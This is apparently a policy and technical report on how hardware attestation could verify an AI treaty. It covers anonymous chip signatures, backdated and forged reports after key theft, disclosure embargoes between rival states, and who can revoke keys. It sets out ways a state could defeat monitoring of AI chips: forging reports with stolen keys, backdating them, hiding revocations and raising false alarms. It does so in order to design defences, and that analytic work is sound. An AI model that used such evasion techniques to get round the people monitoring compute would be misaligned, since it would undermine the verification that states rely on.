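A large quantum computer could break DAA and EPID by calculating f from a base and a tag. Researchers have built replacements that should resist this attack, but their signatures were very large. Jeudy and Sanders report that an earlier lattice-based scheme had signatures of about 850 megabytes that took hundreds of seconds to make and check. A 2024 scheme based on hash functions reduced this to 11.8 megabytes and about 90 seconds with 1,000 signatures on the revocation list.

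Jeudy and Sanders released their own lattice scheme in July 2025. Its signatures are about 170 kilobytes with ten entries on the revocation list and 5.3 megabytes with 1,000. A signature in the 2010 version of EPID is 257 bytes when the list is empty.

In the earlier lattice scheme, the signer disguised each entry on the list and proved in zero knowledge that it had done every step correctly, so the proof grew with the list. In the new scheme, a public calculation disguises the entries, and the verifier can repeat it. The signer sends one short number for each entry and a single zero-knowledge proof whose size does not depend on the list. Each entry adds about 5 kilobytes to the signature, and the rest of the signature is about 118 kilobytes.

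The new scheme also protects chips from malicious lists. Older security proofs assumed a trusted party wrote the list, but a hostile verifier could add specially constructed entries to learn something about a signer's secret. According to Jeudy and Sanders, theirs is the only post-quantum scheme with a proof that covers this case.

The scheme's speed is an estimate based on its components, because its designers have not yet implemented it. Its security depends on several structured-lattice problems (NTRU and versions of Learning With Errors and Short Integer Solution), and a fast algorithm for any of them could break it. Signature size would probably not be an obstacle in a data centre. With 1,000 entries on the revocation list, 10,000 chips each sending one report a day would produce about 53 gigabytes of signatures a day.

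### Could states use anonymous chips?

DAA and EPID were designed for laptops, film players and driving licences, so applying them to an AI agreement is an inference. Random bases would clearly not work, because an inspecting state that asked for 10,000 reports could not tell whether they came from 10,000 chips or from one. Without stealing a key, the other state could keep one chip on permitted work, have it sign every report, and use the other 9,999 as it liked.

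A fixed base would prevent this. If the inspecting state set one base for each month, every chip would have one tag that month. The inspecting state could count the tags to learn how many chips were reporting, but it could not learn where they were or follow a chip from one month to the next. An agreement that limited computing power would probably require states to declare the number of reporting chips anyway.

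Inspectors could also use the tags during a visit. They could have a chip sign with that month's base, then check whether its tag was among those already received. The inspected state would reveal the locations of only the chips that inspectors visited. But the state could still extract the secrets from its own chips and sign with them elsewhere, and neither the count nor the inspectors' check would detect this.

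If inspectors found a false report, they could list its base and tag to block the key, but they would not know which chip to examine. The owner would know, because that chip would start failing the test, but would have little reason to tell them. The revoked chip could also keep computing. An agreement could therefore require the owner to hand over a chip for inspection whenever inspectors revoked a tag, and count the chip as missing until the owner did so. Inspectors would also find fewer false reports than in Brickell and Li's example, because a false statement about a training run leaves nothing to trace like the pirated film key in that example.

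Anonymity towards the inspecting state would also depend on who made and programmed the chips. If an American manufacturer kept copies of the chips' secrets, the United States might be able to trace every report from a rival's chips, while the rival could not trace American ones. Software on the machine could also identify it. Camenisch (2007) notes in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* that a corrupted host computer can defeat DAA by adding an identifier to each message. A state that ran its rival's monitoring software would have to inspect that software before relying on anonymous signatures.

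## Is evidence signed before the compromise was discovered still valid?

Once an issuer revokes a key, verifiers reject any new report signed with it. A verifier that kept older reports signed with the same key also has to decide whether they still count as evidence. A hospital that rents a server can mostly ignore the question, because it used each report once, to decide whether to send its data. A state inspecting a rival's chips would need the older reports as its record of what those chips had been doing.

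Which attestation reports could be false depends on when someone stole the key, and that date generally stays unknown. The dates of discovery and revocation are on record, and engineers can sometimes work out when the flaw first made a theft possible. In Estonia, for example, ID cards had the ROCA flaw from October 2014, researchers reported it in August 2017, and the government suspended the affected certificates that November, but nobody knows whether anyone had computed a cardholder's private key by then.

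### How a thief backdates a report

A thief who copies a key in December can sign a report dated the previous March, and the signature will be valid. A verifier can trust the date in a signed document only if it trusts the signer. Estonian signature files include a signing time taken from the clock on the signer's computer, and *Time of signing in the Estonian digital signature scheme* (Mets and Parsovs, 2019) points out that the signer can set that clock to any time. If a verifier rejected only reports dated after the theft, the thief would use earlier dates.

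An attestation report cannot be older than the nonce it contains, because nobody could have predicted that random number. It can be newer, because someone who has stolen the key and finds an old nonce can sign it again with different contents. A verifier that received the original report at the time knows which one is genuine but may be unable to convince anyone else. Once a flaw is public, an inspected state could claim that the inspectors had used it to forge an incriminating report.

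A trusted timestamp shows that a report existed by a given time. Whoever holds the report sends only its hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the current time and signs both. Someone who steals the signing key and forges a report in December can't get an honest authority to timestamp it for March.

Mets and Parsovs stress that a timestamp proves only that a signature was made before the stated time. Estonian software displays the timestamp as "Signed on", when "Signed before" would be accurate, and other people can add a later timestamp to a signature they did not make. To narrow the range, they suggest that a signer sign the document, get a timestamp, and immediately sign and timestamp the whole package again. The second signature must then have been made between the two timestamps. In an attestation report, the nonce already sets the earlier limit. If the nonce was issued on 1 March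 and the timestamp is from 2 March, the chip's key signed the report between those two times.

### Public logs

A timestamp authority could lie, or someone could steal its key. An append-only log makes it harder to backdate a record in either case. SK ID Solutions, the company that certifies Estonian cards, records every certificate check in a log in which each entry depends on the ones before it. According to the University of Tartu, the company publishes the log's current hash in the newspaper Postimees. To insert a false entry for 2016, the company would have to change every later hash, including those already in print. Rival states could do the same with attestation reports by publishing a hash each month in both countries.

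*AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026) presents such a log for the controllers that run industrial machinery. A central computer collects attestation reports in batches and signs a checkpoint for each batch. Each checkpoint includes the hash of the previous one. Each device numbers its reports, so a gap reveals a missing one. In an earlier version of the design, the central computer could drop one report and insert another without changing the count. Adding a separate hash of each device's reports fixed this. With 10,000 devices each sending one report per checkpoint, a checkpoint was about 550 kilobytes and the total overhead was about 155 bytes per report, so storage would not be an obstacle.

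The operator of a log can still show different histories to different verifiers. Das and colleagues tested this 200 times, and comparing the two signed versions exposed the conflict every time, but the verifiers have to make that comparison. The log also proves only that a report existed and where it came in the sequence. If a thief forges a report and logs it in March, the log will preserve it just as it would a genuine report.

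### Why Estonia's old signatures stayed valid

In *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip*, published on 5 September 2017, the Estonian Information System Authority told cardholders that everything they had done with the card remained valid. The prime minister added that Estonian signatures would stay valid throughout the European Union, according to Postimees' *Criminals could have theoretically made digital clones*. Cybernetica later gave the technical justification that legally binding signatures in Estonia had always had timestamps, so people could prove they had signed before information about the flaw became available.

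The timestamps prevent a criminal who learned of the flaw in October 2017 from using it to forge a contract with a timestamp from 2016. But someone who knew of the flaw in 2016 could have forged the contract then and obtained a genuine timestamp. Cybernetica's argument therefore depends on nobody having exploited the flaw before the researchers reported it.

It is reasonable to assume that criminals did not exploit the flaw before it was discovered, because they would probably have used it for fraud and their victims would have complained. The assumption is much weaker for a state intelligence service. The cards' public keys were in an open database until September 2017, and Parsovs later found other flaws by analysing certificates collected from it. A foreign service could have built the same collection, noticed the same pattern as the discoverers of ROCA, and secretly broken a few valuable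 keys on its own computers. There is no evidence that any service did this, and RIA knew of no misuse, but a forged signature would have looked genuine.

Signatures can be valid despite this uncertainty because the law does not require proof that the key was secret. Mets and Parsovs read the EU's eIDAS regulation on electronic signatures as requiring that, at the time of signing, the certificate was valid and the algorithm was considered secure. On that reading, a flaw nobody had reported by then does not invalidate a signature. Estonian courts also presume that a digitally signed document is authentic unless someone gives specific reasons for doubt. In one case, a cardholder escaped liability for a former partner's loan after both testified that the partner had taken the card and found its PIN. The two signatures were two minutes apart, about the time needed to swap cards in the reader,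 which helped the cardholder's case.

Estonia also had a strong practical reason not to void old signatures. Its judges sign their rulings digitally, and in 2015 the Supreme Court treated an arrest warrant with an invalid digital signature as unsigned. Voiding every signature made with a flawed card could have opened three years of judgments to challenge.

Officials made the same choice in 2018 with less technical justification. The manufacturer had generated some cards' keys outside the chip, so it could have kept copies from the first day. id.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards* announced that the certificates would become invalid on 1 June but that all earlier signatures, including votes, were "legal and valid". Timestamps could not help separate genuine signatures from forged ones, because the keys were never certain to be safe.

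An AI agreement could not safely copy the Estonian presumption. Forgeries that harm cardholders tend to be discovered because cardholders have good reason to dispute signatures they did not make, but a state that forged reports about its own chips would not dispute them.

### Invalidity dates

Each entry in a revocation list gives the date on which the issuer processed the revocation. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the internet standard for such lists, also allows an "invalidity date", the date on which the issuer knows or suspects the key was compromised. It can be earlier than the revocation date. If an issuer revokes a key in August and gives an invalidity date in January, a verifier can keep the key's reports that were timestamped before January and question the rest.

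Software may ignore this field. The standard procedure checks a certificate against the current date, and support for checking it against a past date is optional. To check archived evidence, an inspecting state would therefore need software that reads the field and supports past dates. Practice also varies between issuers. Mozilla, which sets rules for companies that certify websites, tells them to backdate the revocation date when they learn of an earlier compromise, because some software treats the revocation date as the date of compromise. Mozilla acknowledges that this is an exception to the standard's recommended practice.

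The larger problem is that the invalidity date may be a guess. An issuer that learns more can publish an earlier date, so a report that passed last year may fail this year. Signers can also abuse the date. For example, a state that regretted signing an incriminating report could claim that its key was stolen the day before it signed. The other side would want evidence before accepting that date.

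### European rules for old signatures

ETSI, a European standards body, publishes procedures for checking signatures long after they were made. The current version is *SIST EN 319 102-1 V1.4.1:2024* (2024), which an EU regulation published on EUR-Lex makes a reference standard for officially recognised validation services.

Mets and Parsovs explain that if a certificate can only change from valid to invalid, a later revocation doesn't affect a signature that a timestamp shows existed while the certificate was valid. Suspension breaks this rule because a suspended certificate can become valid again. Mets and Parsovs suggest changing Estonian law so that signatures made during a suspension are invalid only if revocation follows. Slovakia avoids the problem by prohibiting suspension.

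The verifier also has to preserve proof of the certificate's status. ETSI's *Disposition of Comments EN 319102 1v0120* (2015) notes that a timestamp on a signature does not cover the certificate or its revocation status. Estonian files therefore include a signed confirmation that the certificate was valid. Timestamps expire too, so an agreement lasting decades would need further upkeep. BankID's *Signature Validation*, a guide to a Norwegian signing service, tells customers who rely on some kinds of timestamp to get new ones before the old ones expire.

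These rules establish whether a certificate was valid on a given day, which is what a court usually needs to know, but they do not detect signatures that a thief made while the certificate was still valid.

### Keys that the device erases

A forward-secure signature scheme protects old reports by destroying the keys that signed them. Suppose a device starts with a random secret, s1, and uses it to sign January's report. At the end of the month it calculates

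s2 = H(s1)

where H is a one-way hash function, and erases s1. It signs February's report with a key made from s2, then calculates s3 and erases s2. The issuer certifies the public key for each month in advance. A thief who breaks in during December gets s12 and can calculate s13, but cannot work backwards to s11. The thief therefore can't forge November's report, even without a timestamp authority or log to prevent backdating.

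A forward-secure chain works in the opposite direction from the hash chains in Intel's and AMD's processors. In those processors, new firmware can calculate old keys but not future ones, so a patched machine can recover from a flaw. Patching a device that uses a forward-secure chain isn't enough, because the thief can calculate every later key until the device starts again with a new secret.

The scheme fails completely if the device derives s1 from the root secret in its fuses. The device can erase s1 from memory, but anyone who later extracts the root secret can recalculate s1 and every key that followed. Choosing s1 at random avoids this only if nobody can recover an old copy. If the device keeps its secrets in an encrypted file, for example, an owner could save the January file and decrypt it years later with a stolen root secret. If a flaw allowed it, a dishonest owner could also copy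 each month's key before the device erased it.

Das and colleagues use a hash chain for a different purpose. Their central computer shares a key with each device, so it could forge reports in the device's name. Each device therefore adds a second tag, using a key that it reveals only after a signed checkpoint has fixed the report's contents. Old keys become public, so the log has to prevent backdating. The device also keeps a seed from which a thief could calculate the whole chain, and the design does not try to resist physical key extraction.

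### Running the computation again

Sometimes a verifier can replace old evidence instead of deciding whether to trust it. *Attestable Audit*, a paper from October 2026, describes a developer who wants to show that secret source code has passed a security check. The check runs inside a TEE, which signs a certificate linking the result to a hash of the code. The developer can reuse that certificate for any number of customers.

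If a flaw leads the manufacturer to revoke the TCB version that produced the certificate, the certificate becomes invalid, and the developer has to run the check again on a patched machine. The paper makes no exception for certificates produced before the flaw was discovered. This is sensible, because the certificates contain no nonce and anyone who stole the key could easily backdate one. The paper also describes a similar certificate for compiling source code into a program. Compiling the code again to replace that certificate may produce a program with a different fingerprint, which the developer then has to install everywhere. A reproducible build avoids this because it produces an identical program every time.

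Rerunning a check works when its inputs still exist and the result depends only on them, as with a check of stored source code. It doesn't work for a report that a chip did no training in March, because nobody can go back and observe what the chip did that month.

Inspectors may be able to partly check a declared training run by repeating some of it and comparing the results, if the owner has kept the code, data, starting weights and random settings. Small numerical differences between machines might complicate the comparison. The owner could also have carried out the run later to cover a gap, unless it logged a hash of the results at the time. Even a perfect match would show only that the declared run took place, and other chips could have been doing something else.

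### Two years of monthly reports

None of the sources applies these tools to a treaty, so the following example is inferred from how they work. A state's chips sign a compliance report on the last day of each month for two years. A firmware update at the start of month 6 introduces a flaw that exposes the attestation key. As in AMD's design, the new firmware can also calculate the keys of earlier versions. Researchers report the flaw in the middle of month 20. At the start of month 21, the issuer revokes the old keys, and the state installs a patch and gets new keys.

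In the table, a sound report is as trustworthy as it was before anyone knew of the flaw. A doubtful report may be true, but its signature is no longer enough to prove it. A void report was signed after the flaw was known or after a proven key theft.

| What the verifier has and assumes | Reports 1–5 | Reports 6–19 | Report 20 | Reports 21–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No timestamps; someone may have stolen the key | Doubtful | Doubtful | Void | Sound |
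| Timestamps; nobody used the flaw before researchers reported it | Sound | Sound | Void | Sound |
| Timestamps; the owner may have used the flaw at any time | Sound | Doubtful | Void | Sound |
| Timestamps; evidence that the first theft was at the start of month 12 | Sound | 6–11 sound, 12–19 void | Void | Sound |
| Timestamps; the owner may also have copied the root secret | Sound | Doubtful | Void | Doubtful |

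Without timestamps, even the first five reports become doubtful, because a thief in month 10 could have calculated the old keys and backdated the reports. The second row is Estonia's assumption, though Estonia was more lenient about signatures like report 20 and accepted those made between the warning and the suspension. The third row is a better assumption if the attacker is a rival state, and it leaves 14 months in doubt. In the last row, the patch and new keys achieve little because the owner could calculate the new keys too.

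Records that the owner had no chance to alter could restore confidence in some of the doubtful reports. A second security chip from another manufacturer might have signed its own reports over the same period. The inspectors' notes would help for the days they visited. A power company's meter readings could test some claims. Suppose a report says that 10,000 chips, each using one kilowatt including cooling, were switched off for half of month 9. They should have used about 3.6 gigawatt-hours that month, so a reading of 6 gigawatt-hours would contradict the report. A reading of 3.6 would support it, but would not show whether the chips had been training a model or running one.

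If the owner logged hashes of its results each month, inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work. If 3 of the 14 doubtful reports describe work that never took place, a random sample of 5 reports has a 77% chance of including at least one of them. Rerunning declared work would not reveal secret work done alongside it, so inspectors would still need the meter readings or something similar to account for the remaining chips. If no such records exist, the inspecting state should treat months 6 to 19 as unmonitored.

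## Who should learn of a flaw first when the verifying states are rivals?

Researchers who find a flaw in a product usually follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the manufacturer privately, the manufacturer prepares a fix, and everyone involved keeps the flaw secret until an agreed date, when the researchers publish. This embargo gives owners a chance to patch before attackers learn of the flaw. It works if everyone who hears early wants the flaw fixed, but under an AI agreement some of them might prefer to exploit it.

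### Three embargoes

| Flaw | When the finders told the manufacturer | When the public learned of it | Length of the embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | Early February 2017 (Infineon) | 16 October 2017 | About eight months |
| Foreshadow | January 2018 (Intel) | August 2018 | About seven months |
| MilanLaunchy | 6 January 2026 (AMD) | 12 May 2026 | 18 weeks |

Estonia learned of ROCA on 30 August 2017, almost seven months after Infineon. According to Global Voices, former president Toomas Hendrik Ilves claimed that Gemalto, which made the country's ID cards, seemed to have known since February and had warned commercial customers but not governments. Ilves urged journalists to investigate, so the claim was not yet an established fact.

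A government can go uninformed about a flaw without anyone intending to exclude it. RIA concluded that international notification schemes suit incidents that have already done visible harm, but work poorly for a flaw with no known victims. These schemes would be of little use under an AI agreement, because forged attestation reports leave no visible victims.

The Milan case is more encouraging. Shen and Qin work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, yet they warned AMD, an American company, about its chips and kept quiet until the date it requested. They reported their second attack, BadFuse, on 8 April, five weeks before that embargo ended. The disclosure statement in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* mentions no recipient other than AMD.

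### What a head start is worth

None of these embargoes involved an AI agreement, so this scenario is an inference from their timelines. The US government could ask American chipmakers for early warning of any flaw. If the flaw exposed current attestation keys and the embargo lasted 18 weeks, the United States could sign four false monthly reports before its rival had reason to doubt them.

A state that learned of the flaw first could also extract keys from its own chips and store them, which would help it most if the flaw exposed root secrets, as BadFuse does.

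Even a government that never cheated would benefit from learning of the flaw first, because it could immediately stop relying on its rival's reports while the rival went on accepting reports that might be false. The rival would probably find out later that it had been the last to know, and it could not tell whether the other government had used the time to protect itself or to forge reports.

When a state's intelligence agency finds the flaw, there is no embargo or publication date, and the agency can use the flaw until someone else finds it.

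### Chinese and American rules

China has required manufacturers to report flaws to the government since 2021. Its internet regulator issued the rules with the industry and police ministries, according to the lawyers Duan and Xie. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists the rules as in force. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* reports that vendors must report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days. Two days is rarely enough to prepare a patch, so the ministry will usually know of a flaw before it is fixed.

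Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) adds that nobody may give the information to an overseas organisation or person other than the product's manufacturer. Shen and Qin could therefore tell AMD, but the rule seems to bar them from telling a foreign government or an international inspectorate before publication.

Accounts differ on whether the finder must tell the Chinese government too. Vumetric says anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must do so, while The Record's article-by-article summary puts the two-day reporting duty on vendors. If Vumetric is right, the Chinese government would have had about as much notice of the Milan flaw as AMD.

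American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the National Security Council oversees, to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for use against adversaries (Defense Daily, *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process*). The test is the American public interest, so harm to a rival's ability to check American chips would not by itself favour disclosure. The charter dates from 2017, and it is unclear how closely agencies still follow it.

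American companies have so far shared flaws with their government by choice. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI, and the order called for "voluntary collaboration" with the industry (quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2026). The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened in July. It is in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

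Gold Eagle's task is to send defenders prioritised warnings, so the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) seems to have been too harsh in complaining that the order said nothing about how flaws would reach them. A rival would worry more about the role the order gives to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* reports that the White House also wants Gold Eagle to help the country "continue advancing faster than adversaries".

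The voluntary approach may not last. In December 2026 the NSA was considering a requirement that it get a first look at any significant code-breaking result obtained with AI, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Reuters could not establish whether this would be a formal rule or who would enforce it. If it became a formal rule, both governments would have a legal right to learn of some flaws early, and neither would be required to tell the other.

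China already suspects the United States of having such an advantage. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named two American AI models as a risk to China's infrastructure and wrote that some countries could find many vulnerabilities quickly.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

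On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

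The US government had a long head start. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates the private talks between the companies and the administration to the summer. Britain's cybersecurity agency told reporters on 3 December that the United States had informed Britain through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The public first heard on 2 December, when the NSA issued a warning without details.

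In early December, two AI companies announced that they had been withholding important findings. Outsiders had been unable to detect this reliably. A week earlier, on 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) had offered a reason to suspect that the AI companies were not withholding encryption breakthroughs.

A state that relied on attestation would have learned little from the announcement. AMD's attestation keys use elliptic curves and older TPMs use RSA, and the companies did not say whether either was affected. They also withheld their "exact discovery timelines". An inspecting state would need those dates to decide which old reports to doubt.

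There is a good case for this secrecy, because replacing an algorithm everywhere takes a long time and publishing the method now would let attackers use it before the replacement is finished. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, and Britain's timetable gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. The companies can be more open when the findings endanger nobody. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks in detail because they did not affect any system in use.

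According to Reuters' sources, the US government went beyond secrecy when the NSA asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered cryptography research, and all three did. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that deciding "who sees what when" was the government's job.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, objects to slowing research, though not to careful disclosure. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argues that cryptography owes its strength to decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. A pause would then leave the weakness in place for an adversary to find. She discloses in the article that she co-founded a company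 that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

The record supports Goldwasser on independent discovery. Two teams reported Foreshadow to Intel within three weeks of each other. Anthropic and OpenAI also made separate discoveries, although their statement leaves open whether they found the same weaknesses. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese AI only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, a pause of a few months could use up the American lead. Keeping a method secret is easier to justify than a pause, because it gives defenders time without stopping them from looking for the next flaw.

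### Disclose or keep

In an example devised for this report, states A and B monitor each other using the same type of chip, and A's intelligence agency finds a flaw that lets it forge attestation reports. If A discloses the flaw, both sides patch it, but if A keeps it secret, A can forge reports until the flaw becomes public.

Count one month of undetected cheating as worth 1 to A, and let h be the harm to A from a month of undetected cheating by B. Let k be the chance that B has also found the flaw and is using it, and T the number of months until it becomes public. Compared with disclosing, keeping the flaw is worth

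T × (1 − k × h)

If B can later prove that A knew, A pays a penalty P, such as sanctions or the loss of the agreement. When d is the chance of such proof, A should disclose if

d × P > T × (1 − k × h)

The table uses T = 10, h = 2 and P = 20 for illustration only.

| Chance that B is also using the flaw | Value to A of keeping it | Chance of proof needed to deter A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | More than 50% |
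| 25% | 5 | More than 25% |
| 50% | 0 | Any chance at all |
| 75% | −5 | None needed |

A has the strongest reason to keep the flaw secret when it is confident that B has not found it. A state with much better AI than its rival would often be in that position. As the rival catches up, disclosure becomes more attractive, even to a state that cares only about its own advantage. The example leaves out other uses of the flaw, such as spying on companies that rent the same chips. Those uses would make A more inclined to keep it secret.

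### False alarms

A could also announce a flaw that does not exist. If one of its chips had signed an incriminating report, A could say that anyone might have forged it. It could also use the false alarm to interrupt monitoring while both sides replaced their keys, or to make B throw away expensive hardware.

The week before the joint statement showed how disruptive a warning can be when outsiders cannot check it. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that seemingly mixed messages from government and industry left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was. Bitcoin plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. The discovery was real, but an invented one could have had the same effect. Britain's agency could vouch for the discovery because the United States had shared it, whereas a rival would have had only the NSA's word.

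Some claims of a flaw are easy to test. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that if an attack fully breaks a signature scheme, anyone can run it and check that it signs messages of their choice. A could prove its claim without revealing the method. B would choose a chip and a random message, and A would return the message signed with that chip's attestation key. This would prove that A had the key, but not how A got it, since an American agency, for example, might have obtained it from the manufacturer.

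Partial results, such as an attack that only saves some work, are harder to verify. Cryptography Engineering notes that a machine-checked proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what its author claims. B would also need to see the proof, which would probably reveal the method. VandeHei writes that the AI companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. A treaty that ignored every claim without a demonstration would have ignored that warning.

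One compromise would be to let a state's report of a flaw, made without a demonstration, start an investigation but not cancel existing evidence. The reporting state could also be required to accept extra inspections of its own chips until the investigation ended. This would be a small burden for an honest state, but it would increase the monitoring of a state that raised the alarm to escape it.

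### Arrangements between rivals

The simplest remedy is for the finder or manufacturer to notify both states at the same time. This removes the head start, but both states could then exploit the unpatched flaw during the embargo. Each would have to doubt reports from the other's affected chips, starting on the day of the notice.

Leaving the attack method out of the notice would help only for a while. AMD's 2021 bulletin on the Milan flaw gave no technical details, and nobody had shown publicly that the flaw was exploitable. Shen and Qin searched old bulletins for promising flaws, picked that one and worked out the attack. A state agency could do the same with a treaty notice, perhaps much faster with AI. China would also have to exempt such notices from its ban on sharing flaws overseas, and the United States would have to give up any right to learn of flaws first.

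A neutral technical body could receive reports from finders in either country, reproduce each attack, and notify both states together. It would be most useful against false alarms, because its engineers could test a claim without revealing the method to the other state. But it would hold a collection of working attacks that intelligence agencies would want to steal, and staff on loan from the two states might pass the attacks to their governments. The body would also need people with rare skills. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only US federal agency able to test the top AI models for dangers, so many of the qualified people already work for one of the two states.

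The body also could not keep a flaw from the manufacturer's government for long, because an American company under American law would have to write the patch for the chips in this report.

A sealed commitment lets a party prove later that it knew of a flaw by a given date, without revealing the flaw now. The finder writes a description, adds a long random number and publishes only the hash of both. When the embargo ends, the finder releases the description and the number, and anyone can recompute the hash. The random number prevents a rival from testing guessed descriptions against the hash. If Anthropic and OpenAI had published such hashes in the summer, they could have kept their timelines secret in December and still proved them to a sceptical government years later.

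A commitment shows that a party knew of a flaw by a certain date, but the party may have known earlier. A state that plans to exploit a flaw will not publish a commitment. An agreement could therefore place the duty on manufacturers, who would commit to every vulnerability report on the day it arrived and give the finder a signed receipt. They would publish one hash every day, including days with no reports, so that a new hash did not reveal a new flaw. They would also have to open every commitment eventually, because otherwise they could commit to many different accounts and reveal only the convenient one.

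In the example of A and B, such a system would raise d, the chance of proof, for flaws that a government learned about from a manufacturer, but it would not help with a flaw that an agency found on its own and reported to nobody.

Rewards would encourage other people to find those flaws. The two states could pay anyone who demonstrated a new way to forge attestation reports, and agree to publish it after a fixed period. China already encourages companies to reward finders, but its rules forbid selling information about vulnerabilities, so a Chinese researcher would need permission to accept foreign money. Companies would also need legal protection. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, warns that they will hesitate to report flaws to Gold Eagle if doing so exposes them to lawsuits or damages their reputations.

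No reward is likely to persuade an intelligence agency to give up its own discovery, but more outside finders would shorten the time the agency could use it. If they cut that time, T, from ten months to five, and B had a 25% chance of using the flaw too, keeping the flaw secret would be worth 2.5 to A instead of 5. Any chance of proof above 12.5% would then deter A.

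## Who would hold the power to revoke keys under a treaty?

Once two states know that a key may have leaked, someone has to decide whether to keep trusting it. In commercial attestation, the manufacturer usually decides which keys to revoke and which firmware versions are current, although customers can be stricter, as the Secret Network was. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains that the standard internet design separates these roles: the hardware vendor vouches for a chip's keys, a verifier judges the report, and another party acts on the result.

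Anyone can refuse to accept a key, but only the issuer can certify a new one under its own root. A manufacturer can therefore exclude a chip from attested work, wherever verifiers rely on that manufacturer, by revoking the chip's key and declining to certify another.

### What a government could order

Suppose states A and B limit AI training by treaty and check each other using chips from a company in A. A's government could order the company to revoke the certificates of B's chips. B could then no longer use those chips to prove its compliance, and A could present the missing attestation reports as a breach.

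A's government could also order the company not to revoke compromised keys. If A had extracted keys from its own chips, the company could leave those keys off its revocation list. B would go on accepting reports forged with them, because it could not tell from the list that any keys were missing.

No published proposal for AI agreements appears to discuss such orders, so these examples are inferred from how attestation works. A similar fear arose over nuclear weapons. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, recount that the United States considered helping Pakistan secure its nuclear arsenal by sharing control technology. Pakistan's government worried that the technology might let the United States stop it from using its own weapons, and nobody found a way to resolve this concern.

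The danger is greater if chips need permission to run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes a scheme in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. Whoever issued the licences could cripple a rival's data centres. Ansari expects many states to reject such concentrated power, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, works by consent and cannot disable a facility remotely. A treaty could limit the damage by requiring separate keys for attestation and licensing, so that revoking an attestation key would affect only what a chip could prove.

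### Can the other side check the chips?

B would depend less on the company's word if it could inspect the chips itself, but Harack and colleagues doubt that it could. Nobody knows how to image tens of billions of transistors, spread over dozens of layers, without destroying the chip. Nor can anyone prove that two advanced chips are identical, so taking some apart does not show that the rest can be trusted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more hopeful, and suggests stripping and scanning a random sample of chips layer by layer, saving time by examining a different layer in each of several copies.

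Harack and colleagues acknowledge that sampling works better against a plot that needs thousands of altered chips than against one that needs a single altered chip. Scanning would also miss a copied secret, because a company could keep a record of a chip's root secret without leaving a mark on the silicon.

Ansari considers supply-chain tampering by states, such as putting a backdoor in a whole production run, a more serious threat than state attacks on individual chips, because a state could not realistically take apart thousands of chips one by one. This reasoning holds for attacks meant to disable controls on every chip, but a state that wants false reports may need to open only a few.

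Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that today's confidential computing, the technology behind TEEs, is probably good enough to start checking commercial AI models. But it was not designed to withstand attacks by great powers, and Harack warns against relying on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. Parties to a treaty that used it should expect to revoke keys regularly.

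None of these works appears to specify who could revoke a key, on what evidence or how quickly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* comes closest. It says that secure revocation seems necessary when a verifier does not trust the chip's designer, partly to stop the designer from abusing its usual power to sign firmware. It also suggests that revoking the vendor's key might let the parties give a verifier of their choice the power to approve a chip's software.

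### Four ways to share the power

The following comparison and the treaty terms after it are inferences, based partly on proposals for sharing control of licences. A and B still use chips from a company in A. In the first case, A extracts keys from its own chips and denies it when B produces evidence. In the second, A falsely announces that its keys have leaked, hoping to halt monitoring.

| Who decides | Who can revoke alone | Who can block | A denies a real leak | A invents a leak |
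|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer | The company, or A's government through it | The same | The key stays in force | The company revokes the key and monitoring stops |
| An international body | The body | No state by vote, but A can withhold chips and records | The body revokes the key if it gets enough evidence | The claim fails if the body insists on proof |
| All parties, signing jointly | Nobody | Any signer | A refuses to sign and the key stays in force | B refuses to sign and monitoring continues |
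| Each party, for its own checks | Each party | Nobody | B stops accepting the key | B can go on accepting it |

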